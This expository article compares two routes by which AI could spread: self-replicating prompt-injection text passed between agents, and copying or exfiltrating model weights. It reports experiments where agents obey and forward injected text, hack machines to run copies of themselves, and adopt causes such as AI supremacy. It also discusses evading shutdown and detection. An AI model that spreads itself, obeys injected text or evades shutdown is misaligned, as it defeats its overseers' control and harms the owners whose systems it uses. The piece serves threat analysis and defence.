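# Self-replicating prompts and weight exfiltration as two routes by which AI could spread itself

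## What is copied on each route, and what a copy needs to run

Self-replication in AI covers two different processes. In the first, a few kilobytes of text spread through AI assistants that other people run and pay for. An assistant reads the text in an email or a shared file, wrongly acts on it, and passes it on to where another assistant will read it. In the second, the model's own files, which for a large model come to a hundred gigabytes or more, move to a new machine and run there without needing the old one. People discuss the two together, and sometimes call both "worms", because in both cases new copies appear without a person making each one. However, the two processes differ in nearly everything a copy needs before it can do anything.

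### Models, harnesses and agents

A language model is a neural network, and training it means repeatedly adjusting a very long list of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines weights as the parameters that represent the strength of connection between the network's nodes. After training, the weights are an ordinary but very large file, and anyone who has the file and enough hardware can run the model.

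The developer of an open-weight model has put the weights file up for download. Other developers keep the file on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface (API). The customer's software sends a prompt, meaning any input such as text or an image, and receives the model's output but not its weights. Some models are available both ways. When Moonshot AI released the weights of its model Kimi K3 in July 2026, Willison (2026) noted in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that the download was 1.56 terabytes and that seven hosting providers were already selling access to the model.

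A model by itself turns input into output and stops. To send mail or run commands, it needs a harness, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a loop in which to act. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses "agent" for the harness and the model working together, and treats "scaffold" as another word for harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* distinguishes the two terms, using "scaffolding" for the system prompt and tool descriptions, and "harness" for the loop that calls the model and decides when to stop. The distinction hardly matters for copying, because both are text and ordinary software, and tiny next to the weights.

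OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that became very popular in early 2026, keeps these parts separate. According to its *Agent runtime* documentation, each agent has a folder of text files that hold its operating instructions, persona and tone, name, user profile and long-term memory. The harness loads these files into the prompt when a session begins. The model is set separately in the configuration, by provider and model name. If an owner changes the model but keeps the files, the agent will still have its old persona, instructions and memory, though its competence may change.

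### Why an assistant can mistake data for instructions

An assistant that handles mail has to read messages from strangers. Prompt injection is text in such material that the assistant wrongly treats as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, traces the problem to the way developers build applications that use language models. They join their own instructions and the untrusted content into a single prompt, then treat the response as though a firm boundary had separated the two. He gives the example of a recruiting tool whose prompt asks the model to score a CV against the job requirements, with the CV following as data. If the candidate has hidden a line in the CV asking for approval, the model may act on it, even though the candidate has no access to the recruiter's system.

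Databases had a similar weakness, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Programmers solved it with parameterized queries, which guarantee that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no such guarantee, because it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, regardless of who wrote which part. Developers can make injection harder by training a model to give priority to their instructions or by marking untrusted passages, but David C thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully eliminate the problem. He describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that someone without its privileges can trick into using them on their behalf. The worst outcome is roughly what would happen if the attacker had direct control of the assistant's tools.

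Injection works only some of the time. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in its second key update, described success rates as declining, although sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards around half of the time when they had ten attempts. A message that spreads by itself may get only one reading per mailbox. If the ten attempts were independent, each would have about a 7% chance of success. This is only a rough indication of how much less often a fixed piece of text would succeed than a persistent attacker, because human attackers learn from failures, and defenses and models have both changed since the report.

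### What text needs in order to spread

An injection that works once spreads only if the model reproduces the input in its output and the assistant delivers that output to new agents. Text with this effect is a self-replicating prompt. *Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) describes both requirements and presents an experimental worm built for email assistants.

A self-replicating prompt needs only a few things, but all of them depend on other people's systems. An AI assistant has to read the prompt, follow it, and be able to write to a channel such as outgoing mail or a shared document. Another assistant then has to read from that channel and follow the prompt too. If the first assistant can summarize mail on its user's screen but cannot send anything, the injection may still succeed, and the summary may be wrong or harmful, but the prompt cannot spread. If the assistant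 can send mail but the recipients read it themselves, the result is spam. The assistant also has to reproduce the prompt closely, because a paraphrase may no longer work as an injection.

In return, the text requires no server, no account and no special hardware of its own. Each assistant's owner has already provided those.

A hop is one completed step of spread, from one assistant or host to the next. The reproduction number is the average number of new copies that each copy produces, and spread grows only while it is above one. Both terms apply to text and to models. The 2026 essay *Personality Self-Replicators* sets aside the related case of persona texts, which shape the character a chatbot adopts, because they spread only when people repost them.

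### What a model needs in order to run elsewhere

Weight replication means copying a model's weights to another machine and running them there. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a Palisade Research study, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) treat the prompt, weights and harness together as a copy. Weights alone would give a working model with no task or tools. The researchers counted a run as successful only when the model on the new machine answered requests.

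The copying process needs permission, granted or stolen, to read the weight file, a connection fast enough to move the file in a useful time, and enough disk space at the destination. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, the largest open-weight model in the Palisade study, takes up about 119 gigabytes.

Large models also need graphics processing units (GPUs) with enough memory to hold the weights. Air and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on two H100 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, which cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent, while the smaller Qwen3.6-27B needed a single A100 at $1 to $2 an hour. These costs are modest, but few servers reachable from the internet have suitable GPUs, which makes it difficult for a model to spread without its owner's help. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is likely to be finding machines that are equipped, reachable and vulnerable, a step they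 did not test.

The largest open-weight models require much more hardware. AMD (2026) published a configuration for Kimi K3 that spreads the model over eight GPUs with 288 gibibytes of memory each (a gibibyte is about 7% more than a gigabyte). The weights alone fill about 191 gibibytes on each GPU. Kimi K3 has about 2.78 trillion parameters but uses only about 103 billion of them for each token, because it consists largely of 896 "expert" sub-networks per layer and selects 16 of them at a time. This saves computation but does not reduce memory use in the same proportion. The next token may use different experts, so a machine that hosts a copy has to keep the whole model loaded.

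Finally, a copy needs inference software (the program that loads the weights and answers requests), correctly installed and configured for the machine. This is a hurdle in practice. In the Palisade runs with Qwen3.6-27B, the weights reached the target machine 27 times, and the model served requests there in 16 of those cases.

Unlike injected text, a copy of the weights that meets all these requirements runs on its own machine and calls no outside model, so its original developer has no service to withdraw.

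### Copying public weights and taking guarded ones

Weight exfiltration means moving guarded weights out of their owner's control without permission. It is a narrower term than weight replication, which also covers downloading an open-weight model and starting it on a second server.

The distinction matters because most experiments involve weights that were already public. Air and colleagues had open-weight Qwen models copy their own files. They also tested Claude and GPT models, which run behind an API and cannot access their own weights, so they gave these models the Qwen files to copy. When Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, the model that started on the compromised machine was Qwen. In some runs the agent did not transfer the files from the first machine, because it had found that it could download them from Hugging Face, the public site where developers post open weights. An agent could not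 do this with a model whose weights are not public.

Air and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Pan and colleagues (2025) that also used an open-weight model, Qwen2.5-32B, and gave it direct access to the target machine. Results like these are evidence about setting up a model on a target machine and, in the Palisade case, about breaking into that machine first. They provide very little evidence about whether a model could get its weights out of a network that its developer is actively guarding. Air and colleagues list this as an additional barrier for a rogue frontier system, which would have to exfiltrate its weights or recreate them.

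They also distinguish whether a system can replicate if it tries (capability) from whether it tries (propensity). The Palisade agents had explicit instructions to replicate, so their success rates measure only capability.

Replication of public weights can still be harmful. The *International AI Safety Report*'s 2025 update put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Copying and running a model of that standard takes bandwidth, hardware and setup, but no theft.

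### API-only replication

API-only replication shares features with both injected text and copied weights. An agent copies its defining files to a new machine and starts a harness there, while a model hosted by someone else still generates every output. *Personality Self-Replicators* is about this kind of agent. It credits RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, with describing it first, under the label "API only".

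In the essay's harmless example, a user asks her OpenClaw agent to copy itself to a cloud hosting service. Overnight, the agent uses her account to create a virtual server, fetches the OpenClaw software from its public repository, copies its personality files across, and starts the new instance. Two agents now run with the same persona and instructions.

A prompt copy needs a server, a harness, and an account with a model provider. The server can be an ordinary one without a GPU, and some hosts offer small servers for free. The harness is a free download. The copy also needs a way to pay for model calls, which are a continuing cost. A weight copy doesn't have that cost, but it needs continued access to GPUs, either paid for or taken from someone else.

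An API-only agent resembles a self-replicating prompt in that everything specific to it is text. But a self-replicating prompt only briefly takes over somebody else's assistant, while an API-only agent has its own machine and running process and can keep acting when no one sends it anything. It still depends on whoever hosts the model, and a provider that recognizes the agent can refuse its requests. If the developer is the model's only host, its refusal cuts the agent off from that model, whereas an agent using Kimi K3 could be reconfigured to use another of the seven providers that Willison counted, or eventually a private copy.

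### How large the files are, and how long they take to move

*Personality Self-Replicators* puts the files that define an OpenClaw agent at about 50 kilobytes. This is consistent with the default limits on OpenClaw's *Configuration* page, which allow the harness to load at most 20,000 characters from any one defining file and 60,000 in total. In plain English text, which takes one byte per character, the total limit is 60 kilobytes. For the model, the essay assumes 500 billion parameters stored in FP16, which uses two bytes for each. The model would therefore take up one terabyte, 20 million times the size of the text.

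At 10 megabits per second, the essay's figure for a slow home upload speed, uploading 50 kilobytes (400,000 bits, at eight bits per byte) takes 0.04 seconds. Uploading one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes 800,000 seconds, a little over nine days. The table gives upload times for the other files and for a connection a hundred times faster.

| What moves | Size | At 10 megabits per second | At 1 gigabit per second |
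|---|---|---|---|
| Defining files of an OpenClaw agent | 50 KB | 0.04 seconds | under 0.001 seconds |
| The same with a generous allowance for history and notes | 1 MB | 0.8 seconds | 0.008 seconds |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 119 GB | 26 hours | 16 minutes |
| 500 billion parameters at two bytes each | 1 TB | 9.3 days | 2.2 hours |
| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 14.5 days | 3.5 hours |

Parameter counts alone are a poor guide to how much data has to move, because the number of bytes per parameter varies. The assumed two bytes is a common format, but developers often use fewer. The Qwen file works out at about one byte per parameter, and Kimi K3's at a little over half a byte. At two bytes per parameter, Kimi K3's file would be 5.6 terabytes instead of 1.56.

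The connection speed matters even more. Servers that can run large models usually sit in data centers, where 10 megabits per second would be very slow. Air and colleagues report 30 to 60 minutes for each replication, and moving 119 gigabytes within an hour takes at least about 264 megabits per second. The nine-day figure therefore applies to a home connection, not to an unguarded server. The owner of guarded weights can deliberately create a similar delay with an egress limit, a cap on how much data may leave a protected network in a given time. Such a cap can delay the copying of a terabyte file by days or weeks, but it is no use against 50 kilobytes of text, because any limit low enough to hold up the text would also stop the network's ordinary email.

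## Why researchers worry about each route, and how spread would differ

Much of the discussion of self-copying models starts from a capability that Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, called autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. The work came from METR, a research group that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do four things without human help:

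- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by committing crimes online
- turn that income, or anything else it controls, into more computing power
- install its own weights and harness on new systems, and improve itself
- recognize that a strategy is failing and adopt another

Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left weight exfiltration out of their definition of autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA), because they wanted a threshold that would still be useful after somebody had leaked or stolen the weights. ARA is therefore a threat model (an account of what could go wrong and how) for weight replication in general, and an open-weight model can meet the definition without any security failure.

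Kinniment and colleagues worried mainly that replication makes other risks hard to bound. A safety test normally shows what one copy of a system can do in a limited time. If the system can spread outside human control, the tester has to consider what thousands or millions of copies could do over years. The copies could spend their money on more copies, write themselves better harnesses, or train more capable successors. Even crude harms such as ransomware become serious at that scale. The researchers thought this applied both to systems that people release to do damage and to systems that pursue aims nobody gave them.

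The agents of 2023 were far below the threshold. Four agents built on GPT-4 and Claude completed only the easiest of twelve tasks, and the researchers thought that even the tasks the agents failed were much easier than replicating in the real world. That result is now of historical interest, but the definition is still in use.

### Rogue replication

In 2024 METR published another threat model, rogue replication, which Air and colleagues summarize as treating agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a distinct class of threat. Evading shutdown was not one of the four ARA abilities. Adding it shifts the focus from what one system can do to whether anyone could get rid of a population of them.

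*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which cites METR, argues that most other dangerous capabilities make an existing risk worse, whereas reliable replication would leave people unable to control the system by monitoring API calls or shutting down servers. The point about API calls applies only to a copy that runs its own weights, because an agent that calls a hosted model is still visible to the host.

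For an organization that deploys agents, the problem looks more like bad record-keeping. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a company that believes it has decommissioned an agent while copies keep running elsewhere. The copies use resources and take actions that others can still trace to the company, though nobody there oversees them. Because they run on many organizations' systems, no single party has the authority to shut them all down. The framework treats this as close to the limit of what a deployer can handle by governing its own agents well.

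*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, an essay written at CeSIA, an AI safety center in Paris, presents a much more alarmed version. It argues that once a copy can reliably earn more than its GPU costs, say $1 an hour, the number of copies can grow exponentially, though it will probably level off. Eradication would then be nearly impossible, because people would already have shared the weights file widely and one surviving copy could start the process again. The essay puts the chance of an irreversible, gradual loss of control at 60% if such systems can also adapt well enough to hide and resist shutdown. It predicts that the earliest versions will be unimpressive and perhaps easy to stop.

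The argument about eradication may well be right that nobody could delete every copy of the weights, but it doesn't establish how many copies would be running, how much they could do, or whether they could be stopped. A weights file does nothing until someone runs it, and running it takes hardware that costs money every hour. Sellers of computing power can refuse customers, and a large operation is easier to notice than a small one. Rogue copies would also be bidding for GPUs against lawful users with far more money.

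### The case for worrying about text-defined agents first

*Personality Self-Replicators*, posted in March 2026 by a writer using the name eggsyntax, applies the same worry to API-only replication. It argues that copying the few small text files that define an agent like OpenClaw takes far less skill than getting a model's weights out of a company, so such agents should start spreading at a lower level of capability, and therefore sooner. On this argument, models at that level are also less dangerous than a model that could steal its own weights, which might be capable enough to make an AI takeover a real risk. The harm should therefore look more like that of computer viruses: scams, phishing, spam, and wasted computing power and bandwidth.

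Computer viruses are still costly. One example, from eggsyntax, is the malware network Emotet. Law enforcement agencies from eight countries seized servers and made arrests in 2021, but Emotet was spreading again within a year.

The premise about skill is right about copying but much less convincing about survival. Of the four ARA abilities, API-only replication makes only installation easier. The agent still has to pay for model calls, deal with obstacles, and find somewhere to run. eggsyntax points to free hosting, to experiments in which agents try to support themselves financially, and to people who would help such agents for money or out of conviction, but concedes that it is very hard to separate hype from real earnings. Some commenters who had used agents doubted that agents could manage this. One said that nearly all the agents he had tried got stuck on the tests websites use to keep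 out bots. Another, who ran an OpenClaw agent for research, found that capable models were expensive and that his agent kept asking for permission, even to do things he wanted done.

These are individual impressions from the spring of 2026, and objections about ability tend to become outdated quickly. The observation about permission is about propensity, which need not rise as models become more capable. In the same discussion, eggsyntax put the chance of serious harm from self-replicating agents in 2026 at under 20%, excluding scams started by people. Another commenter gave even odds that such agents would appear at all by the end of the year.

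Whether text-defined agents come sooner than self-copying models depends on whether the models' weights are guarded. Text-defined agents are certainly easier to copy than guarded weights, but open-weight models need no theft. Two months after the essay, Air and colleagues reported that a 27-billion-parameter model had copied itself to machines it had broken into and started up there. eggsyntax had argued in March that open-weight models were still poor at long tasks, so the first wild agents would have to call one of a few commercial models, whose providers could cut them off. A commenter expected open-weight models to match March's leading models within six to nine months. That period is now over, and agents can fall back on much stronger open-weight models, including Kimi K3, than they could in March. eggsyntax expected the two threats to merge at about this point, because a misaligned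 agent with a good model of its own is harder to shut down.

The premise about harm has the same weakness, because it depends on any model that can replicate its weights also being very capable. That is plausible for guarded weights, but the Palisade result shows that it is not for public ones. And an API-only agent may be calling the best model on the market, so its individual actions could be more skilled than those of a small model on a stolen server. A better reason to expect less harm from API-only agents is that somebody else can switch off their model.

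Several replies to *Personality Self-Replicators* were about its title. One commenter thought "personality" was too close to "persona", which usually means a character produced by a prompt and a model's training together. They preferred to call OpenClaw agents scaffolded systems. Another suggested "prompt viruses". eggsyntax replied that a scaffolded system includes the model, and the point was that the model doesn't have to move. A third commenter distinguished the part of a character that comes from the prompt, which such an agent can rewrite freely, from the part that comes from training, which it can't change while it rents a commercial model. The term "API-only replication" avoids the problem by making clear that the model isn't copied.

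### What has to keep working

A self-replicating prompt works only if a model follows it at every hop. If the developer updates the model so that the text no longer works, every copy aimed at that model becomes harmless at once, including copies in mail that no assistant has read yet. Until then, the text can persist. *AgentWorm* (2026), a study of self-spreading text among OpenClaw agents, tested agents whose configuration files already held the text. It was still there after five restarts in all 90 trials, so recovery would have depended on an owner or a software change.

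An API-only agent can keep running after the machine it came from is cleaned up, but it depends on several businesses. eggsyntax lists four ways to stop one: the hosting company can shut down its server, the model provider can refuse its requests, payment services can cut off its money, and security researchers can exploit flaws in its harness. Each has limits; for example, an agent might use hosting that no single company controls or switch to another model. Noticing the agent is the first difficulty, because from outside it looks like any other web application that calls a language model. One commenter expected the volume of activity to reveal such agents. eggsyntax was less confident, since providers already process tens of trillions of tokens a day and a successful agent would try to blend in.

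Air and colleagues write that "there is no single off switch" for copies that run their own weights. The owner of each machine can turn off the copy on it, but that doesn't stop the others. Air and colleagues contrast the 30 to 60 minutes that one replication takes with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion, a figure from a 2024 report by the security company Mandiant. The comparison is rough because the 10 days cover intrusions of every kind, and many intruders try to stay quiet. A working copy of a model may be easier to notice, since it occupies a GPU that the owner presumably bought for some purpose. But large transfers of model files and new inference servers are routine at organizations with many GPUs, so the signs are easy to dismiss.

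In return for this independence, a weight copy has to keep finding machines that can hold it.

### When injected text keeps spreading

For a self-replicating prompt, the reproduction number *R* is a product of three quantities:

*R* = *n* × *p* × *q*

Here *n* is the number of other assistants that read the text because of one affected assistant, *p* is the chance that a reader obeys it, and *q* is the chance that a reader passes the text on intact if it obeys.

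Suppose, for illustration, that each affected assistant exposes 10 others to the text before someone removes it, that half of them obey it, and that 40% of those pass it on intact. Then *R* = 10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2. One copy leads to two, then four, and the tenth hop produces 1,024 new copies. Now suppose that better training lowers the chance of obeying from 50% to 15% and nothing else changes. *R* falls to 10 × 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.6. The average chain then contains 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5 copies, counting the first, so 100 initial copies would lead to a total of about 250. The injection still works on about one in seven of the assistants that read it, and it may harm anyone it reaches, but it cannot sustain an outbreak.

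The *n* in this formula depends on how long an assistant stays affected, because one that stays affected for longer reaches more readers. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) calculate the number of handoffs a session makes while affected by dividing the rate at which it sends out the harmful material by the rate at which sessions recover or someone contains them. They multiply this number by the chance that a recipient adopts the behavior to get the reproduction number, *R*. Cleaning up twice as fast therefore halves *R*, just as halving the number of contacts would.

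Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, derived the threshold for a particularly simple case, in which the infectious item was an image rather than text. In each round, agents pair off at random, one asking a question and the other answering. An infected questioner infects its partner with probability β, and an infected agent recovers with probability γ. If *c* is the share of agents that carry the image, then in a large population

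d*c*/d*t* = β*c*(1 − *c*)/2 − γ*c*

The first term is new infections, which require an infected questioner and a healthy partner. It is divided by two because only half of the agents ask questions in any round. The second term is recoveries. When very few agents carry the image, 1 − *c* is almost one, so the infection grows if β is greater than 2γ and dies out otherwise. So *R* is β/2γ. With β at 0.8 and γ at 0.1, *R* is 4 and the infection settles at 75% of the agents. Raising γ to 0.4 lowers *R* to one, and the infection disappears. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) uses the same condition in its analysis of defenses.

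Above the threshold, having more agents in a population gives it little protection. Gu and colleagues calculate that if every contact infects and no agent recovers, reaching a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than reaching a million.

*AgentWorm* applies this kind of model to a real product. It assumes 40,000 OpenClaw agents, each in contact with five others per cycle, and takes its success rates from laboratory trials. This gives 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 new infections per cycle for the most compliant language model, MiniMax-M2.5, and 5 × 0.40 = 2 for the most resistant, Kimi-K2.5. The study's graphs label these figures R₀, the usual symbol for a reproduction number, but they count the infections caused in one cycle, not over an infection's whole life. A separate calculation that includes recovery puts the reproduction number between 21 and 32, depending on the language model, if owners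 clean up 5% of affected agents per cycle.

These numbers are a projection, and the weakest input is the figure of five contacts per cycle. The laboratory tests measured how often the text worked on an agent that received it, but not how many agents an ordinary OpenClaw user's agent talks to. In the study's graphs, the infection dies out when there is one contact per cycle instead of five and owners clean up half of the affected agents each cycle. This is an exception to the study's conclusion that cleanup alone cannot prevent an outbreak.

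The success rates, however, understate spread. A trial counted as a success only if the agent kept the text, ran a harmful command and passed the text on, but the command is irrelevant to spread. Kimi-K2.5 often blocked the command and still passed on the text, so the text propagated in 55% of its trials, although only 40% counted as successes.

Wu and colleagues also warn against reading a reproduction number straight off a one-step test because real agents contact the same partners repeatedly, populations are finite, failures can share a cause, and a population can contain different models. Their general formula uses a table of how many infections each type of agent causes in every type, and *R* is the growth factor that the whole table implies (its largest eigenvalue). An average over all agents can therefore mislead. If one company runs a vulnerable model throughout and its agents talk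 mostly to each other, text can spread there while the average across all companies stays below one.

### The same calculation for weights

When a model spreads by breaking into machines and copying its weights there, the average number of new copies each copy makes is the number of suitable machines it finds before someone shuts it down, times the chance of getting in, times the chance that the model then runs. Air and colleagues measured the last two in the laboratory. Leaving out refusals, Qwen3.6-27B got full control of the target in 28 of 48 runs and had a working copy there in 16 of those 28. That is one working copy for every three runs, so each copy would have to find more than three such targets on average for the number of copies to grow.

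The figure of three comes from a laboratory test in which the researchers gave each target a GPU and one easy flaw, with no defenses behind it, and told the agent where the target was. Outside the laboratory, the first factor could be far below three, but nobody has measured it.

Transfer time sets the pace only while there are machines left to take. If every copy made one more each hour and none were lost, a single copy would become about 17 million within a day. There are probably far fewer suitable machines than that, so copies multiplying this fast would run out of machines within hours. After that, growth would depend on how quickly new machines appeared and how quickly owners recovered the old ones. Self-replicating prompts have no comparable transfer time, so their pace depends on how often assistants check their mail, which may range from seconds to days.

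A copy that rents its hardware must earn enough to cover the rent, which is the economic test in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*. If the hardware rents for $1 an hour, a copy that earns 90 cents an hour will stop when its savings run out. A copy that earns $1.10 an hour saves 10 cents an hour, so it needs ten days to save the $24 that would run a second copy for one day. Copies would spread slowly this way unless they earned well above their costs, and they would leave payment records.

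The Rogue Replication Timeline, an unofficial variation on the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, describes a wave of rogue AIs that follows the open release of a capable enough model in mid-2026 and reaches about 100,000 instances by November. In the story, 70% of them just earn money, mostly for the people who launched them. November 2026 has passed without any public report of a rogue population anywhere near that size. The scenario's author offered it as a prompt for debate, so the failed prediction is weak evidence about the mechanism, though it does count against the assumed speed.

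### Whether copies would get better at spreading

The selection argument is that *R*, treated so far as fixed, would rise. If copies differ in ways that affect how well they spread, the versions that spread best will become common without anyone intending it. *The AI Risk Spectrum* predicts that these will be copies that evade detection, earn money efficiently or resist interference. The CeSIA essay adds that selection would act on goals as well as abilities, favoring systems that act to preserve themselves. eggsyntax describes two kinds of optimization working together, since an agent can solve problems during its lifetime and also pass on changes to its defining files.

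Selection can do this only if copies vary and their descendants inherit the variations. Copied weights stay the same unless someone trains them further, which takes more hardware than running the model. The prompt, memory and harness can vary between copies because they are text and software. Selection could also favor one model over another, but only among models that developers have already made. In the near term, even copies that carry their own weights would therefore evolve mainly through their text.

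Text varies easily, but its changes may not be inherited reliably enough for selection to act on them. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024), researchers had language models pass a text along a chain, each writing its own version of the one it received. The texts drifted toward attractors, which are levels of properties such as toxicity or positivity that the chains tended to return to. The pull was stronger for toxicity than for length. This drift differs from selection because it moves text toward what models tend to write, whether or not that helps the text spread. The experiment did not involve self-replicating prompts, but *AgentWorm* found a similar effect in text that did spread. When agents restated the instructions in their own words, the wording became vaguer and less authoritative with each hop, and 74% of hops succeeded, compared with 96% when agents passed on a stored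 file that no model rewrote. If hops were independent, the restated version would survive five of them about 22% of the time and the stored file about 82%.

So text survives if models forward it unchanged, but selection needs variation, and the rewriting that produces variation also degrades the text. API-only agents come closest to combining exact copying with variation, because they can copy their files exactly and then edit them deliberately. One commenter on *Personality Self-Replicators* pointed out that such agents could also merge with each other or adapt to a threat before meeting it, which organisms cannot do. Others were skeptical, with one asking how exactly the variations would arise and another noting that replicators that are too efficient use up the resources they live on. eggsyntax accepted that being able to mutate and spread doesn't guarantee success: "Plenty of evolutionary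 lineages go extinct." The underlying model also limits what any edit can achieve, and an agent that rents its model can raise that limit only by switching to a better one.

Selection also has little effect while *R* is below one, because lineages usually die out within a few hops, before small advantages can accumulate. Once a varied population exists, countermeasures affect which variants survive. A commenter compared this to antibiotic resistance, because a measure that removes most of the agents and then stops will leave behind the ones best able to survive it. eggsyntax agreed, provided that evolution is under way, and thought the danger smaller if there are only a handful of replicators and they hardly mutate. They differed more about the early stages. eggsyntax wanted hosting companies, model providers and financial services to plan ahead, because it may be possible to stop such agents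 only before they have spread far. The commenter thought that inept early replicators might do some good by using up resources that a more capable successor could otherwise use.

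## Laboratory experiments on text that makes AI assistants pass it on

In the laboratory, researchers can measure two of the three parts of the formula for text's reproduction number: how often an assistant obeys the text it reads, and how often it then passes the text on intact. Since 2024 they have tried this with simple mail assistants, OpenClaw agents and small teams of coding agents, and in OpenAI's own training tasks. The success rates range from zero to 100%, depending mostly on the model and on what the agent's owner has told it or allowed it to do.

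### The first demonstrations

Cohen, Bitton and Nassi published the first demonstration in March 2024. They named their worm Morris II, after the Morris worm that disrupted the internet in 1988. They worked at Cornell Tech, the Israel Institute of Technology and the software company Intuit, according to Elgan, in *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*. They built their own email assistants and ran them on ChatGPT, Gemini and LLaVA, an open-source model that also accepts images. An infected message counted as a success only if it made the model reproduce it and do some harm, such as leaking personal details or sending spam. Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models* described the work as a laboratory demonstration, and nobody else's mail was at risk.

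A later version of the paper measured how the worm's performance changed with the number of hops and the amount of other mail in the prompt. The test assistants searched their stored mail for relevant messages before writing a reply, so an infected message had no effect until a search retrieved it. Cohen and colleagues also built a filter that caught every worm message in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary ones.

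Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, extended the idea to groups of agents that divide up a task and send each other messages. In such a group, only one agent may read outside material, while another has access to the files or accounts an attacker wants. Lee and Tiwari found that infected text could spread through the group even when the agents did not share all their messages. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and found that the stronger model carried out the instructions more competently once infected, so it was not safer. Labeling each message as coming from another agent reduced the spread considerably, but only when combined with other safeguards.

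Developers have since replaced all of these models, so the success rates from 2024 are a poor guide to current assistants. But each of the 2026 studies below found at least some newer models that also copied injected text into their output.

### Agents that keep files between sessions

*AgentWorm*, the source of the previous section's projection for 40,000 agents, reports success rates measured on unmodified OpenClaw agents on a closed network. The researchers paired each of three ways of delivering the text (a web page, an add-on from the OpenClaw marketplace, and a direct message) with each of three kinds of harmful command. They ran each of the nine combinations 50 times on each of five models, for a total of 2,250 trials.

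Across all models, 63% of the trials succeeded. The success rate was 84% for MiniMax-M2.5, 78% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 56% for both GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super, and 40% for Kimi-K2.5. The method of delivery mattered about as much as the model. Add-ons succeeded 82% of the time, direct messages 55% and web pages 51%. GLM-5 is the clearest case of misplaced trust in add-ons, which succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 39% for both web pages and messages.

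These figures come from trials that gave the attacker up to three attempts, each with up to eight turns of conversation. On the first attempt alone, the average across the five models was 46%. That figure is a better guide for text that gets only one chance, but it is probably still too high for email, because the attacker has no way to answer the assistant's questions through a message that has already been sent.

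The researchers also ran 90 chains of up to five hops. Chains that passed along a link to a stored page averaged 4.1 hops, and those that used an add-on averaged 4.8. Chains in which each agent had to write the text out again averaged 3.0. These chains apparently ran on MiniMax-M2.5, the study's default and most compliant model, so the results are close to a best case for the worm.

To test whether the weakness was specific to OpenClaw, the researchers adapted the attack for Hermes Agent, an independently written harness that scans add-ons before installing them. The adapted attack succeeded in 57% of 60 trials, compared with 91% for add-ons on OpenClaw with the same model. This supports the claim that the problem lies in a design the two harnesses share. It does not show that the same text can spread from one harness to the other, because the researchers had to change the attack.

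Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, tested that kind of crossing directly in three open-source agent frameworks, starting each chain with a single message from an ordinary account. The text made three hops within each framework, and three more in a chain that ran from one framework to another, with no human help and no changes along the way. The agents' scheduled turns for reviewing pending work were enough to keep the chain moving.

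For now, the study is good evidence that text can cross between frameworks but weak evidence about how often it would. It reports that GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash complied 100% of the time, both on one hop and over several, but it gives no number of trials. A 100% rate could mean three successes out of three or 300 out of 300, which would justify very different conclusions. Zha and Wang responsibly withheld the names of the frameworks and most of the details while the maintainers worked on fixes, so other researchers cannot yet check the result.

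### Text that spreads by persuasion

In Morris II, the mail store did part of the copying because it kept incoming messages word for word. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, studied text that has to persuade the agent to pass it on. They use "mind virus" for an idea or goal that leads agents who adopt it to spread it to others. They had a language model write variants of the texts, tested how well each one spread, and used the best as the starting point for the next round. This is the selection process discussed in the previous section, except that the researchers did the selecting.

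The first setting was a team of six coding agents with a shared task list. One agent started infected and could only send messages. Each agent had 30 turns. Each text promoted one of four causes: the welfare of whales, the welfare of AI systems, the supremacy of a particular country, or the supremacy of AI over people. An agent counted as infected only if its memory file clearly argued for the cause at the end, as judged by another model.

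The harmless causes spread on nearly every model. In one run, a team of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents left its coding work to plan a project on translating whale calls. The AI supremacy cause spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those running Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. Even on Gemini, agents took the most serious action, trying to query the surrounding cloud system, in only one of 20 trials. Infected agents much more often talked about converting or "purging" teammates who had not joined.

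When the first agent could send the text to only one teammate, which had to pass it on to the rest of the team, few agents adopted the cause. Much of the spread in the fully connected team had therefore come from one persistent agent that messaged everyone.

The second setting tested longer chains. The agents resembled OpenClaw agents and lost their conversation history after every session, so anything they passed on had to be saved in their files. Infected agents met uninfected ones in pairs, for up to ten hops, and the share of newly infected agents at each hop was used to estimate the chance of transmission.

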